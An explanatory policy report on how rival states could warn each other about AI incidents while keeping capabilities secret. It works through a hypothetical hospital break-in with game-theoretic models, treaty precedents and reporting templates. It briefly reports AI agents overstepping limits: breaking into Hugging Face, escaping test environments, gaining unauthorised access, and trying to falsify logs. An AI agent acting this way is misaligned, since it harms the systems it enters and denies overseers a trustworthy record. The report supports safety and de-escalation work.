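# Why rival states might warn each other about AI incidents while keeping their capabilities secret

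## What an AI incident warning contains

An AI incident warning is a message from one state to another that an AI system has caused, or may soon cause, unintended harm. The system is often an AI agent, which is software built on a large language model that pursues a goal over many steps, running programs and accessing other computers with little human direction. An agent that a company runs in one country can end up inside a network in another, and the government there may be unable to tell quickly whether it faces a malfunction or an attack.

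In late September 2026, after nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for messages about dangerous incidents. But the broadcaster VOA reported that President Trump does not want to share the American lead in AI with China. These positions are compatible only if a government can report an accident without revealing what its systems can do.

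Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In a version of this example, which this report calls the hospital case, State A's AI agent breaks into a hospital network in State B, and B must decide whether to retaliate.

### What State A can say and what it can leave out

Suppose A's government learns of the break-in before B has worked out who is responsible. It could send the following:

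> At about 02:00 on Tuesday, an AI agent run by a company on our territory entered the network of your university hospital. Nobody at the company or in our government ordered this. The company cut off the agent at 04:30, and we have found no other copies running. Please disconnect the hospital's booking server and keep its logs.

B now has A's account of what happened, whose system it was, whether it was intentional, whether the agent is under control, and what B should do next. This is all information about the incident, and B could act on all of it without knowing the name of the model behind the agent.

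Capability information covers what a state's AI systems can do, how its engineers build them, and how far ahead they are. A has left out all of it, including the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model and let anyone with enough computers run it), the training methods, the test scores, and the size of A's lead. A has also left out the technical cause of the failure, since explaining why an agent failed tends to involve explaining how it works.

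International law has a precedent for this kind of message. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) obliges a state to notify others "forthwith" of an accident that has sent, or may send, radioactive material across a border in amounts that could matter for their safety. The state must then supply eight kinds of data as they become available, including the time and place, the facility, the make-up of the release, the weather and the protective measures outside the site. The list also includes the cause, though on the natural reading a state must explain it only as far as it bears on the release across the border. The convention does not require the state to disclose the reactor's design. It also does not cover intention, so it is no precedent for that part of an AI incident warning. A state that measures fallout rarely has to ask whether its neighbour meant to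 send it, whereas B's decision on whether to retaliate depends on whether the incident was intentional.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has a template for AI incident reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items and makes seven compulsory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, the submitter's identity, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The system's name and version, any link to its training data and the steps to reproduce the failure are optional. A reporter can therefore leave out most of what a rival would like to learn.

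The template still fits the hospital case imperfectly. Naming the organisation that developed or deployed the system is optional, but B needs to know who owns the system more than anything except whether the harm was intended. Supporting material is compulsory and could reveal A's capabilities. The OECD definition of an AI incident also includes deliberate misuse, so a real attack on the hospital would count. An incident warning is narrower, because in it A claims that the harm was unintended.

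A state could disclose still less. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes that states give notice of offensive AI operations that could harm civilians. These operations are not accidents, but an accident warning could take the same form. The state would confirm that it had held an internal review and share its conclusion on proportionality, but not the underlying evidence. This protects secrets well but leaves the recipient with little beyond the state's word. The paper also concedes that a government could avoid the duty altogether by never making the internal finding that triggers it.

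### Messages that resemble a warning

A threat sets a condition that the receiver must meet to avoid harm. It works only if the receiver believes the sender can carry it out, so a state making a threat has a reason to display its capabilities, while a state reporting an accident usually has a reason to hide them. The two messages can still be worded alike. Either could begin "Our agents got into your hospital", and B would have to look for a condition, or for a request such as the one about the booking server, to know which it had received.

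In an arms-control declaration, a state tells a rival what it has. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, suggests that the United States and China exchange the locations of major data centres and updates on their internal AI capabilities, so that each could judge whether the other was approaching a catastrophically dangerous system. Such an exchange consists entirely of capability information, which a warning reveals only incidentally, if at all. The same communication line can carry both kinds of message. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how the American and Russian centres support arms-control measures and also carry ad hoc messages outside any treaty.

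Rivals might also share safety research, but this means passing on methods that may be useful for more than safety. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, name four risks of joint work: it could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular to catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a malicious partner the chance to do harm, e.g. by planting a backdoor in shared software. They recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. It could do so because the early locks were simple enough to explain without compromising weapons secrets. A state that issues a warning describes an event and does not teach its rival a method. Bucknall and colleagues consider common standards for reporting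 incidents a promising subject for cooperation, and they note that any such standard would have to settle which information goes to whom.

Public incident databases serve readers the reporter doesn't know. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers cases from reputable news outlets, and the AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, indexes harms and near harms after human review. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) classifies reporting systems by features including their policy goal, who submits and receives reports, and whether reporters may stay anonymous. A warning between states differs from a database on all of these features. It is meant to steer one government's decision within hours, and its sender has to give a name because an anonymous note could not establish whose agent was in the hospital.

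Confidential reports to a domestic regulator fall somewhere between the two. California gives developers of large frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or less if lives are in imminent danger. According to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the reports cover the nature of the incident, its date and whether it involved the use of a frontier model, and are exempt from the state's public-records law. Such a report could give a government information to use in a warning, but too slowly to help B much.

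There is still no agreed definition of a reportable incident. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), which examines the agent incidents of 2026, argues that one organisation's own framework cannot replace a definition adopted by everyone an incident affects. The argument concerns laboratories, cloud providers and regulators, but the paper also cites an encouraging cross-border case, in which Israeli and Jordanian emergency responders developed a joint procedure for earthquakes.

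### Reports that also reveal a capability

Incident information is easy to separate from capability information in the message about the hospital, but harder to separate in a sentence like "our agent escaped its test environment". Developers test agents on computers that they have tried to seal off from the outside, so an escape should clearly be reported, but the report also reveals something about the agent's skill. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents went beyond their intended boundaries and gained unauthorised access to external systems. A government that reported such an incident to a rival would be admitting that it has agents able to do this.

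How much B learns about A's capabilities depends on why the escape succeeded. The escape suggests a strong agent if it exploited a flaw that no human had noticed, but only a careless engineer if someone had left a connection open. If A doesn't disclose the cause, B cannot tell which happened, and A keeps a good part of the capability information secret. However, B also cannot check its own test environments for the same weakness.

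Advice can also reveal A's capabilities. Telling B to change the passwords on the booking server reveals almost nothing. But if A tells B to fix a previously unknown flaw in its scanner software, B learns about the flaw and also that A's agent can find such flaws.

Some of the incidents that most deserve a warning are hard to report without also revealing something secret. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up criteria for deciding which AI incidents call for an international response. Three kinds of event trigger escalation in their scheme before anyone has confirmed harm: a model assists with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a model's weights leave the developer's control, or the developer loses control of the system itself. Reporting that a model gave someone real help with a weapon reveals that the model is capable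 of it. A report of stolen weights reveals less about what the model can do, but a rival would learn that the developer's defences had failed and that someone else had a copy.

If the agent in the hospital ran on a model that anyone can download, B could already have tested what the model can do, so a full warning from A would reveal almost no secrets. Whether a warning reveals capability information therefore depends on what the receiver already knew as well as on the wording.

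A also has to decide how much of what it records to send. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts, a full description of an agent routinely covers its functions and permissions, and may also cover its memory state, tools, code, logs and the data it can reach. A's investigators may need all of that, but B needs very little of it to protect a hospital, unless it doubts A's account. A must then find a way to prove the account while showing only part of the record.

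### Terms from game theory

Whether B should believe A depends on A's incentives. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has concise terms for describing them.

*Private information* is something one side knows and the other does not. State A knows whether it ordered the break-in, just as the seller of a used car knows whether the car has been in a crash. Modellers represent each thing a player might privately know as a separate version of that player, called a *type*. There is only one State A, but B has to choose its response without knowing whether A is the "accident" type or the "attacker" type.

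B's *prior* is the probability it gives to a claim before new evidence arrives, and its *posterior* is the probability it gives afterwards. Suppose a coastguard knows that 10 of every 100 boats in a strait carry smuggled goods, so its prior for any one boat is 10 percent. It then spots a boat sailing without lights. If 9 of the 10 smugglers and 9 of the 90 honest boats sail without lights, half of all unlit boats are smugglers and the posterior is 50 percent. The missing lights are evidence of smuggling because smugglers are far more likely than honest crews to sail without them. If both groups did so at the same rate, the posterior would equal the prior.

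An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs in which no side gains by changing its strategy alone. For example, if everyone drives on the right and expects others to do the same, a driver who switches to the left only gets hurt. Everyone driving on the left would also be an equilibrium. A situation can have several equilibria, and some can be worse for everyone than others.

Types *separate* when they send different messages and *pool* when they send the same one. Suppose an airport has a red customs channel for travellers with goods to declare and a green one for the rest. Travellers separate if they all choose truthfully, and the officer can then tell who has goods to declare. If they all take the green channel, they pool, and the officer learns nothing from their choice. Types may pool in the hospital case, because an attacker who wants to avoid retaliation would also like to say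 that it was an accident.

*Cheap talk* is a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and that nobody can check. "I was just about to call you" is a familiar example, and "our agent did it by mistake" is another if A adds nothing to it. A *costly signal* is an act that the receiver believes because a sender of the other type would lose too much by doing it. A firm can afford a ten-year guarantee on its washing machines only if they are solid, because repairing poor ones would bankrupt it. A might send a costly signal by switching off every agent of the same kind for a month, which an attacker in the middle of an operation would find very hard to accept.

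*Verifiable disclosure* is evidence that a sender can show or withhold but cannot freely fake. Server logs could serve as such evidence for A if B had grounds to trust them. In the Hugging Face break-in, according to VOA, the agents themselves tried to falsify the logs.

A has private information about both the incident and its own capabilities, and a single message may give B evidence about both. Can a warning make B more confident that the break-in was an accident without much changing what B believes about A's capabilities? If so, does the warning benefit only A, by sparing it punishment, or B as well?

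## How a warning can prevent mistaken retaliation

If the break-in at the hospital was an accident and B retaliates anyway, both states suffer from a fight that neither needed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gave a now-standard account of how governments that weigh the likely losses can still end up fighting. He wanted to explain why two sides go to war when they could have agreed on the final settlement beforehand and avoided those losses.

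### Why states fight when both would prefer a deal

Suppose A and B dispute something they can divide, such as territory. A's share is x and B's is 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the fighting reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, measured in the same units as the prize. A's expected payoff from war is then p − cA, and B's is 1 − p − cB.

A prefers any share above p − cA to a war. B prefers a deal if its own share exceeds 1 − p − cB, which means that A's share, x, is below p + cB. So both states prefer any value of x between p − cA and p + cB to fighting. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two sides' costs of fighting, so the range exists whenever that sum is positive.

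In Fearon's example, two players bargain over $100. War costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each player more than $30, which means one player's share can be anywhere between $30 and $70. The result assumes that there is some true probability of victory, that leaders do not enjoy all-or-nothing gambles, and that the prize can be divided. Fearon considers none of these assumptions especially restrictive.

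A deal therefore exists, but private information about strength or willingness to fight can stop the two sides from finding it. If both are certain they would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 satisfies them both. They could correct the error by comparing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate to get a better offer. Fearon shows that if B's announcement of what it would fight for carries no penalty, B makes whichever announcement brings the smallest demand from A, so A learns nothing from it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected some bluster from St. Petersburg and gave the statement little weight, but Russia did go on to fight.

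States also hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan might have won concessions by correcting the Russian estimate. But the Russians had no reason to believe a mere claim of strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have reduced its chances.

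Japan would have had to disclose information about its capabilities, which would have lost its value once disclosed. In the hospital case, B instead needs to know whether anyone in A intended the break-in. If nobody did, A has good reason to tell B, and doing so doesn't weaken A in a later conflict. Only an attacker has an incentive to lie about intent.

Private information makes a mistaken fight possible but not certain. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is much like explaining why a coin came up heads. Similarly, a warning channel may make mistaken retaliation rarer over many incidents, but nobody could be sure that it prevented retaliation in any single one.

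### Fear of being struck first

B may also retaliate because it fears that the break-in is the start of something larger and that waiting would be dangerous. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980, first published in 1960) illustrates this fear with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

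Schelling then asked whether calculating players would talk themselves into shooting in this way, and found that the intuition is only partly right. In his basic game, each side gets 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 if it strikes a rival who is holding back, 0 if both strike simultaneously, and −0.5 if it is struck while holding back. Each side also has a known probability of attacking through error or irrationality. Both sides hold back as long as both probabilities are below 0.5, but both strike if either is above it. The fear does not build up gradually, because each side can see whether the original risk justifies a strike and has nothing further to worry about if it does not.

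Schelling does find a spiral when each side has an imperfect alarm. An operator can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane or miss a real attack, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A state that fears attack will set its alarm to respond to weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. This puts its rival in more danger, so the rival does the same. Both would be safer with less sensitive alarms, but an agreement to use them is hard to enforce because neither side can easily observe what rule the other will use to interpret a signal.

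Later theorists disputed how much this fear can explain. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, studied games that remain completely stable even though striking first brings an advantage, and concluded that focusing only on first-strike advantages is too narrow. Fearon also doubts that such advantages often cause wars by themselves, but he shows how they make other problems worse. Let A's chance of winning be pf if it attacks first and ps if it is attacked. The deals neither side would break by attacking lie between pf − cA and ps + cB. In the $100 example, if the attacker's chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 percent, the range shrinks from $30–$70 to $40–$60. If it rises above 70 percent, no deal is safe from a surprise attack, even though both sides would still prefer some deals to war.

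An AI agent inside a hospital network is the kind of ambiguous signal that Schelling's alarm model describes. B's defenders have correctly detected an intruder but may misclassify it. Tom's Hardware reported in *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* (2026) that a proposal by American and Chinese negotiators included telling the other country when an autonomous system had done something that country could misread as an attack.

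Schelling discussed this kind of disclosure when writing about President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal for mutual inspection. He accepted that a state may need to hide many secrets and plans from an enemy. But he argued that a state not planning a surprise attack benefits if the enemy knows that, because an enemy that fears such an attack may strike first.

### The hospital case in numbers

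A loses 8 units if B retaliates, whether or not A meant to attack. B's losses depend on the intent behind the break-in and on B's response. The numbers are illustrative and exclude the damage already done to the hospital, which is the same whatever B decides.

| B's response | A attacked deliberately | The break-in was an accident |
|---|---|---|
| B holds back | B loses 10, A loses 0 | B loses 0, A loses 0 |
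| B retaliates | B loses 4, A loses 8 | B loses 6, A loses 8 |

B's worst outcome is to leave an attack unanswered, because A then learns that it can attack freely. Retaliating reduces B's loss to 4. After an accident, B loses nothing more by holding back, but it loses 6 if it retaliates, because it has started a conflict with a state that had not attacked it.

Let q be the probability B assigns to the attack being deliberate. B's expected loss is 10q if it holds back and 4q + 6(1 − q), or 6 − 2q, if it retaliates. The two are equal at q = 0.5, so B retaliates when q is above 0.5.

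Suppose that q is 0.6. B would lose 6 on average by holding back and 4.8 by retaliating, so it retaliates, knowing there is a 40 percent chance that this is a mistake. A loses 8 in every case.

With a fully credible channel between the two states, A can send a warning after an accident but not after an attack, and B knows this. B holds back when a warning arrives and retaliates when none does. B's expected loss is 0.6 × 4, or 2.4, half of what it was. A now suffers retaliation only when it attacked, so its expected loss falls by 3.2, from 8 to 4.8. B learns only whether the break-in was deliberate, and A discloses nothing about its capabilities.

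The warning therefore benefits B as well as A. B would want the channel even if it did not care about A's welfare, because B itself would have lost 6 from the mistake. A also has reason to help pay for B's ability to check warnings. Schelling makes a similar point about two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business. At q = 0.6, A would gain by spending up to 3.2 per incident on making the channel work.

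The channel can also help without being fully credible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals who fear what it might do with very powerful AI. The paper points out that complete reassurance may be unnecessary, since keeping a rival's fear below the level at which it would start a war could be enough. In the hospital case that level is 0.5. A warning that moves B from 0.6 to 0.45 leaves B with serious doubts, but B now does better by holding back.

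### When a channel costs the sender

If q is instead 0.4, B would lose 4 on average by holding back and 5.2 by retaliating, so it holds back even without a warning. A loses nothing, whether it attacked or not.

The credible channel still helps B, whose expected loss falls from 4 to 1.6, but it makes A worse off. If the break-in was an accident, A's warning changes nothing, because B would have held back anyway. If it was an attack, A cannot send a warning, so B notices the silence and retaliates, and A loses 8 that it would otherwise have avoided. Attacks make up 40 percent of cases, so A loses an average of 3.2 because of the channel.

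| Probability of attack (q) | B's cost without and with the channel | A's cost without and with the channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 and 0.8 | 0 and 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 4.0 and 1.6 | 0 and 3.2 |
| 0.6 | 4.8 and 2.4 | 8 and 4.8 |
| 0.8 | 4.4 and 3.2 | 8 and 6.4 |

B gains from the channel at every level of suspicion short of certainty, and gains most near 0.5, where it is least sure what to do. The effect on A reverses abruptly at that point, with the channel leaving A almost 4 worse off on average just below 0.5 and almost 4 better off just above it. So a state that B trusts just enough not to strike may refuse a channel it would want if relations became slightly worse.

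These averages assume that B's suspicion is accurate, i.e. that A attacks in 40 or 60 percent of such incidents. A government may know that its own rate is much lower. If A never attacks, the channel spares it the full loss of 8 whenever B is suspicious enough to retaliate, and makes no difference when B is not. Since A can rarely be sure how suspicious B will be during an incident, it has good reason to want the channel in advance. A state that does plan attacks gains on average only if its rival is already suspicious enough to retaliate without proof.

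Any real agreement would also cover incidents in which the roles are reversed. If each state's agent is equally likely to escape, a state's expected result per incident is the average of its results as sender and receiver. At q = 0.6, the channel saves a state 3.2 as sender and 2.4 as receiver, an average of 2.8. At q = 0.4, the state loses 3.2 as sender and saves 2.4 as receiver, so in this example reciprocity reduces its loss to an average of 0.4 but does not remove it.

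The loss at low suspicion results partly from treating the rate of attacks as fixed. Suppose that a successful attack is worth 5 to A. Without a channel, and with q at 0.4, A gains by attacking because B never responds. With the channel, A would gain 5 from an attack but lose 8, so it stops attacking. A then gives up an average of 2 per incident, while B avoids its entire average loss of 4, so the two states together are better off. A would still oppose the channel unless B offered something in return, but B's gain is now large enough to compensate A.

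### What the calculation takes for granted

The warning is useful only if B would respond differently to an accident than to an attack. Leaders may not be free to do that. Fearon's model treats each state as a single actor, but he notes that the leaders who choose war may not bear its losses, and he thinks this mechanism is very important. In the hospital case, voters might punish a government that did nothing after patients were harmed, whatever the cause. If B lost 3 instead of 0 by holding back after an accident, the value of the channel to B at q = 0.6 would fall from 2.4 to 1.2. If it lost more than 6, B would retaliate even when it fully believed the warning.

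B might also have a reason to fight that has nothing to do with the break-in. Fearon's other main explanation for war is a commitment problem, in which the two sides understand each other perfectly but cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. Suppose that controlling the whole prize is worth 1 per year, that each year's payoffs count for 90 percent of the previous year's, and that A's chance of winning a war is about to rise permanently from 50 to 80 percent. Fighting would reduce B's total payoff by 1. If B fights now, it can expect 4 in total. If it waits, A can offer it at most the whole prize this year, and from next year A will be strong enough to leave B with only 0.1 a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9, so B attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept once A was stronger, even though neither side has misunderstood anything.

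A warning about the hospital would not change that calculation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the race for superintelligence and claims that commitment problems contribute even more than private information to the risk of pre-emptive war. Patell and Guest also distinguish between the two problems. If knowing a state's true motives would reassure its rival, information is enough. If the state would have an incentive to break its promise later, it has to change its own future incentives or options. An incident channel can therefore remove a mistaken reason for war but leave a commitment problem unsolved.

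The calculation also assumes that B can wait for a message. The channel is worth 2.4 to B at q = 0.6, so B should wait as long as the delay reduces its payoff by less than that. If each hour of waiting reduced the payoff by 0.5, B could wait nearly five hours. In a fast-moving attack on several hospitals, the hourly loss could be so large that B had to act within minutes. According to Tom's Hardware, both governments want to avoid one AI system responding to another and escalating the conflict faster than people can intervene. If B had handed the decision to retaliate to an automated system that ignored messages from A, even the most credible warning would not affect the decision.

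Schelling considered a similar problem, which the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had raised at a press conference. Gromyko imagined Soviet bombers taking off because a meteor had appeared on radar, American bombers responding, and each fleet taking the other as proof of a real attack. Schelling thought the two governments would have hours at best to arrange a withdrawal, and possibly no time at all. Both would badly want to convey the truth, but could do so only if they had already thought about what to propose and how to check each other's compliance. He therefore favoured stand-by arrangements with more capacity than ordinary use required.

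Finally, A may prefer to leave B in doubt. Schelling saw this difficulty in his own proposals. The United States wanted to deter Soviet moves against third countries as well as attacks on itself, and that depended partly on the Soviets believing that the United States might be provoked into striking first. Complete reassurance could weaken that belief. Schelling replied that the United States could still threaten limited retaliation, and that the threat might even become more credible if neither side feared an all-out surprise attack.

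A state with powerful AI agents could face the same temptation. If B suspects that the agent in its hospital was a deliberate demonstration, it may be more cautious in an unrelated dispute, and A might value that caution. At q = 0.6, the channel saves A an average of 3.2 per incident. If B's doubt were worth 4 per incident to A, and A expected to attack as often as B suspected, A would turn the channel down. If the next incident were a real accident, a believable warning would save A 8, more than the doubt is worth, but A would have no channel for sending one.

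## How a warning can reduce an accident risk both sides share

A has a second reason to warn B, which doesn't depend on whether B would retaliate. The fault that let A's agent into the hospital may also exist in agents that B's companies run, and one of those could later break into a hospital or bank in A. If the warning prompts B to have those agents checked, it protects A too.

One state's failures have harmed people in other countries before. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the example of criminal groups that stole cyberweapons from the US government and used them, creating new dangers for people around the world. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) similarly observes that AI systems built in one country can shape outcomes everywhere, so the United States and China have reason to cooperate on safety while they compete.

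### When a warning is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that B has an accident that harms A, and h the harm that A would suffer. If A stays silent, its expected loss is p·h. A warning reduces the chance of the accident by Δ, but it also gives B some competitive benefit, which costs A an amount g. A's expected loss is then (p − Δ)·h + g, so A does better by warning when

Δ·h > g.

Suppose h is 40, in the same units as the hospital case, where A's loss from retaliation was 8. The numbers are again illustrative. A can stay silent, send a bare warning like the one about the booking server, or add technical detail about why the agent failed.

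| What A sends | Δ | Δ·h | g | Net gain to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare warning | 0.05 | 2.0 | 1 | +1.0 |
| A warning with technical detail | 0.06 | 2.4 | 3 | −0.6 |

A loses something even by giving the bare warning, because B may avoid a failure that would have set B's programme back. A loses more by sharing technical detail, since an explanation of why an agent failed can help B build a better one. The example assumes that B gets most of the safety benefit just from knowing there is a problem to look for. Adding the detail then raises A's benefit by only 0.4 and its loss by 2, so A does better by sharing only the warning than by staying silent or disclosing everything.

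A's best option depends on h. Below 20, A should stay silent, because it would lose more than it gained by sending even the bare warning. Between 20 and 200, the bare warning is best, although the detailed one also beats silence above 50. Above 200, A should send the detailed warning, because reducing the chance of such a large harm by a further 0.01 is worth more than the extra 2 A loses by including the detail.

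With h at 40, the detailed warning would also become the best choice if it reduced the chance of an accident by more than 0.10, or if A lost less than 1.4 by revealing the details. The reduction could be that large if B's engineers could not find the fault without help, and the loss could be that small if the agent ran on a model B had already downloaded and studied.

Δ, the amount by which a warning lowers the chance of an accident, can't be larger than that chance was without the warning. If the chance was only 0.02, even a perfect warning reduces A's expected loss by just 0.8, which is less than A loses by sending the bare warning. Δ is zero if B already knows about the fault or ignores the message. The benefit also depends on h, which covers only the harm to A. A malfunction confined to B's hospitals may do A no harm, and a hostile government might even welcome it.

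This gain adds to the one from avoiding retaliation, but the two together may not be enough to make A want a channel. When B's suspicion was 0.4, a credible channel left A worse off by an average of 3.2 per incident. Accidents make up 60 percent of incidents, so a net gain of 1 from each warning adds an average of only 0.6 per incident. If A could send its warnings only through the channel, h would have to reach about 127 before the gain from reducing the shared risk offset the whole loss.

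In economists' models, how fast rivals develop AI also depends on the size of the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms that share a risk of disaster can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. In a similar model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the leading firm can benefit from racing a chosen distance past what is safe, then pausing until safety research or its rival catches up. Neither firm needs to care about the other to hold back, because a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

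### Which kinds of safety work rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues give recent cases in which a shared danger led rivals to cooperate. The United States and China have agreed to combat money laundering through cryptocurrency, and in November 2024 their leaders agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could also share a technique that reliably stops an AI system from copying and improving itself without approval, provided that sharing it reduces global risk and reveals nothing sensitive. This condition is stricter than Δ·h > g, which allows A to reveal something sensitive if the safety benefit is large enough.

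They then examine four areas of technical work against their four risks of cooperation, such as helping the rival to catch up or exposing secrets. They judge two areas easier for rivals than the others:

- **Verification** means checking claims about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much computing power a developer used. It mostly confirms what a state has already declared, so it need not improve anyone's AI. But an inspector in a data centre might learn about its security, and a partner might hide a backdoor that lets it fake compliance. Developing the tools in the open, with rewards for finding flaws, would make this harder.
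- **Protocols** are agreed procedures, including standards for reporting incidents. They write down what both sides already know, so they reveal little, though states do try to bend international standards to their own advantage.

Shared infrastructure is harder, because software and computing power for safety research can also serve research on capabilities. Joint evaluations have a related problem. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers try to draw out its best performance, and their techniques can also make the model more useful. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" substantially improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their systems.

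Bucknall and colleagues don't conclude that rivals should avoid the two harder areas, and they leave the specific benefits of cooperation in each area to later work. In terms of the condition above, they compare the areas mainly by g and don't estimate Δ or h. An agreed form for incident reports may have little downside for either state but prevent few accidents, while an exchange about a dangerous fault might be worth making despite a larger downside.

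### How safer technology can lead to bolder use

The condition assumes A can count on the risk falling by Δ, but B may respond to safer agents by using them more. Economists call this *risk compensation*, as when drivers go faster because they have better brakes.

Stafford and colleagues study this shared risk in a model of two states racing to deploy a powerful technology. In each round, a state can wait and learn more, or it can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build. A state with enough knowledge can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most capable version gives the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of a disaster. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, while losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by e, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between the two states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge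 can deploy without risk, which gives states a reason to wait.

In one of their examples, e is 0.3 and one state is a step ahead of the other. Both states always deploy the most capable version if its risk of disaster per deployment is below about 17 percent. Between about 17 and 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard holds back and the leader uses the weaker version. Above about 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which both wait, at least until the laggard catches up. So if researchers reduce the risk from just over 20 percent to just under 17, each deployment becomes safer but the race as a whole becomes more likely to end in disaster. Reducing the risk further does make the race safer, because neither state has a bolder option left.

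The effect is weaker between bitter enemies. They are already willing to deploy their riskiest systems, so an improvement in safety is more likely to reduce the overall danger. Between states that fear each other's victory less, an improvement has to be larger before it does more good than harm. The paper is preliminary and models a stylised race, and its percentages depend on the other numbers in the example. They also describe the least dangerous equilibrium at each level of risk, which real states may not reach.

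Risk compensation could cancel the gain from a warning even if B kept deploying the same kind of agent. Suppose that B's chance of an accident is 0.20 and rises in proportion to how much it uses its agents. A's bare warning reduces the chance to 0.15 at the current level of use. If B feels safer and uses its agents 17 percent more, the chance rises to about 0.175, and the remaining reduction only offsets what A lost by giving the warning. If B uses them 40 percent more, the chance is 0.21, which leaves A less safe than before the warning.

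However, this objection applies more to technical detail than to a bare warning. An explanation of how to repair the fault makes the powerful version safer to use, which encourages boldness in the model. From a bare warning, B learns that a system like its own has just failed, which should make it more cautious until it finds the fault. The model can't show this effect because both states know from the start how risky each version is, so neither can learn that it has underestimated the danger. B might still find a repair by itself and expand afterwards, but A would not have supplied it.

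Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it can reduce the risk substantially. That makes sense for a method that is still improving, but a government whose runaway AI agent is in another country's hospital can't wait. It could send the warning alone immediately and decide later whether to share the technical details.

The model's other main result applies when B is behind but badly wants to win and has technology good enough to give it a chance. B may then gamble on a version it barely understands. It would be more careful if it caught up, because it could get the same performance at less risk. Technical help from A might therefore prevent an accident, though A would lose part of its lead. But if B is too far behind to compete, the same help could bring it close enough to take this gamble. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and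 Risk in International Technology Races*, knowing a rival's capabilities can also make a race safer or more dangerous.

### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) argue for sharing much more than a warning if the rival gives something in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology and checks that states without nuclear weapons are not building them.

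In the model, two states do AI research, and each round of research may bring a discovery or cause a failure that harms both. At some unknown point a discovery will lead to transformative AI, a breakthrough that brings the winner lasting benefit and the loser lasting harm. Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it shares one older discovery with the laggard, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If either side breaks the pact, both do what they would have done without it, such as racing.

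If the leader shares knowledge and the laggard stops racing in return, the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer failures because only the leader is experimenting. Paying the laggard to stop often wouldn't work, because the gap would grow until the laggard could no longer threaten to resume the race, and the leader would then have no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this won't accept the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that stops sharing by resuming the race.

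When the breakthrough matters a great deal and ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable, the pact works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. In one example, both sides keep to it when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. With a gap of three or more, the leader is so confident of winning that it prefers not to share. Lowering the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 makes the pact impossible at any gap, because the leader then fears a race too little to share.

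Stafford and Trager see a precedent in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons objected to a Soviet-American draft that would have permanently divided the world into haves and have-nots, and the final text promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. Evidence on whether such bargains work is mixed. Some studies find that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek nuclear weapons, though one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.

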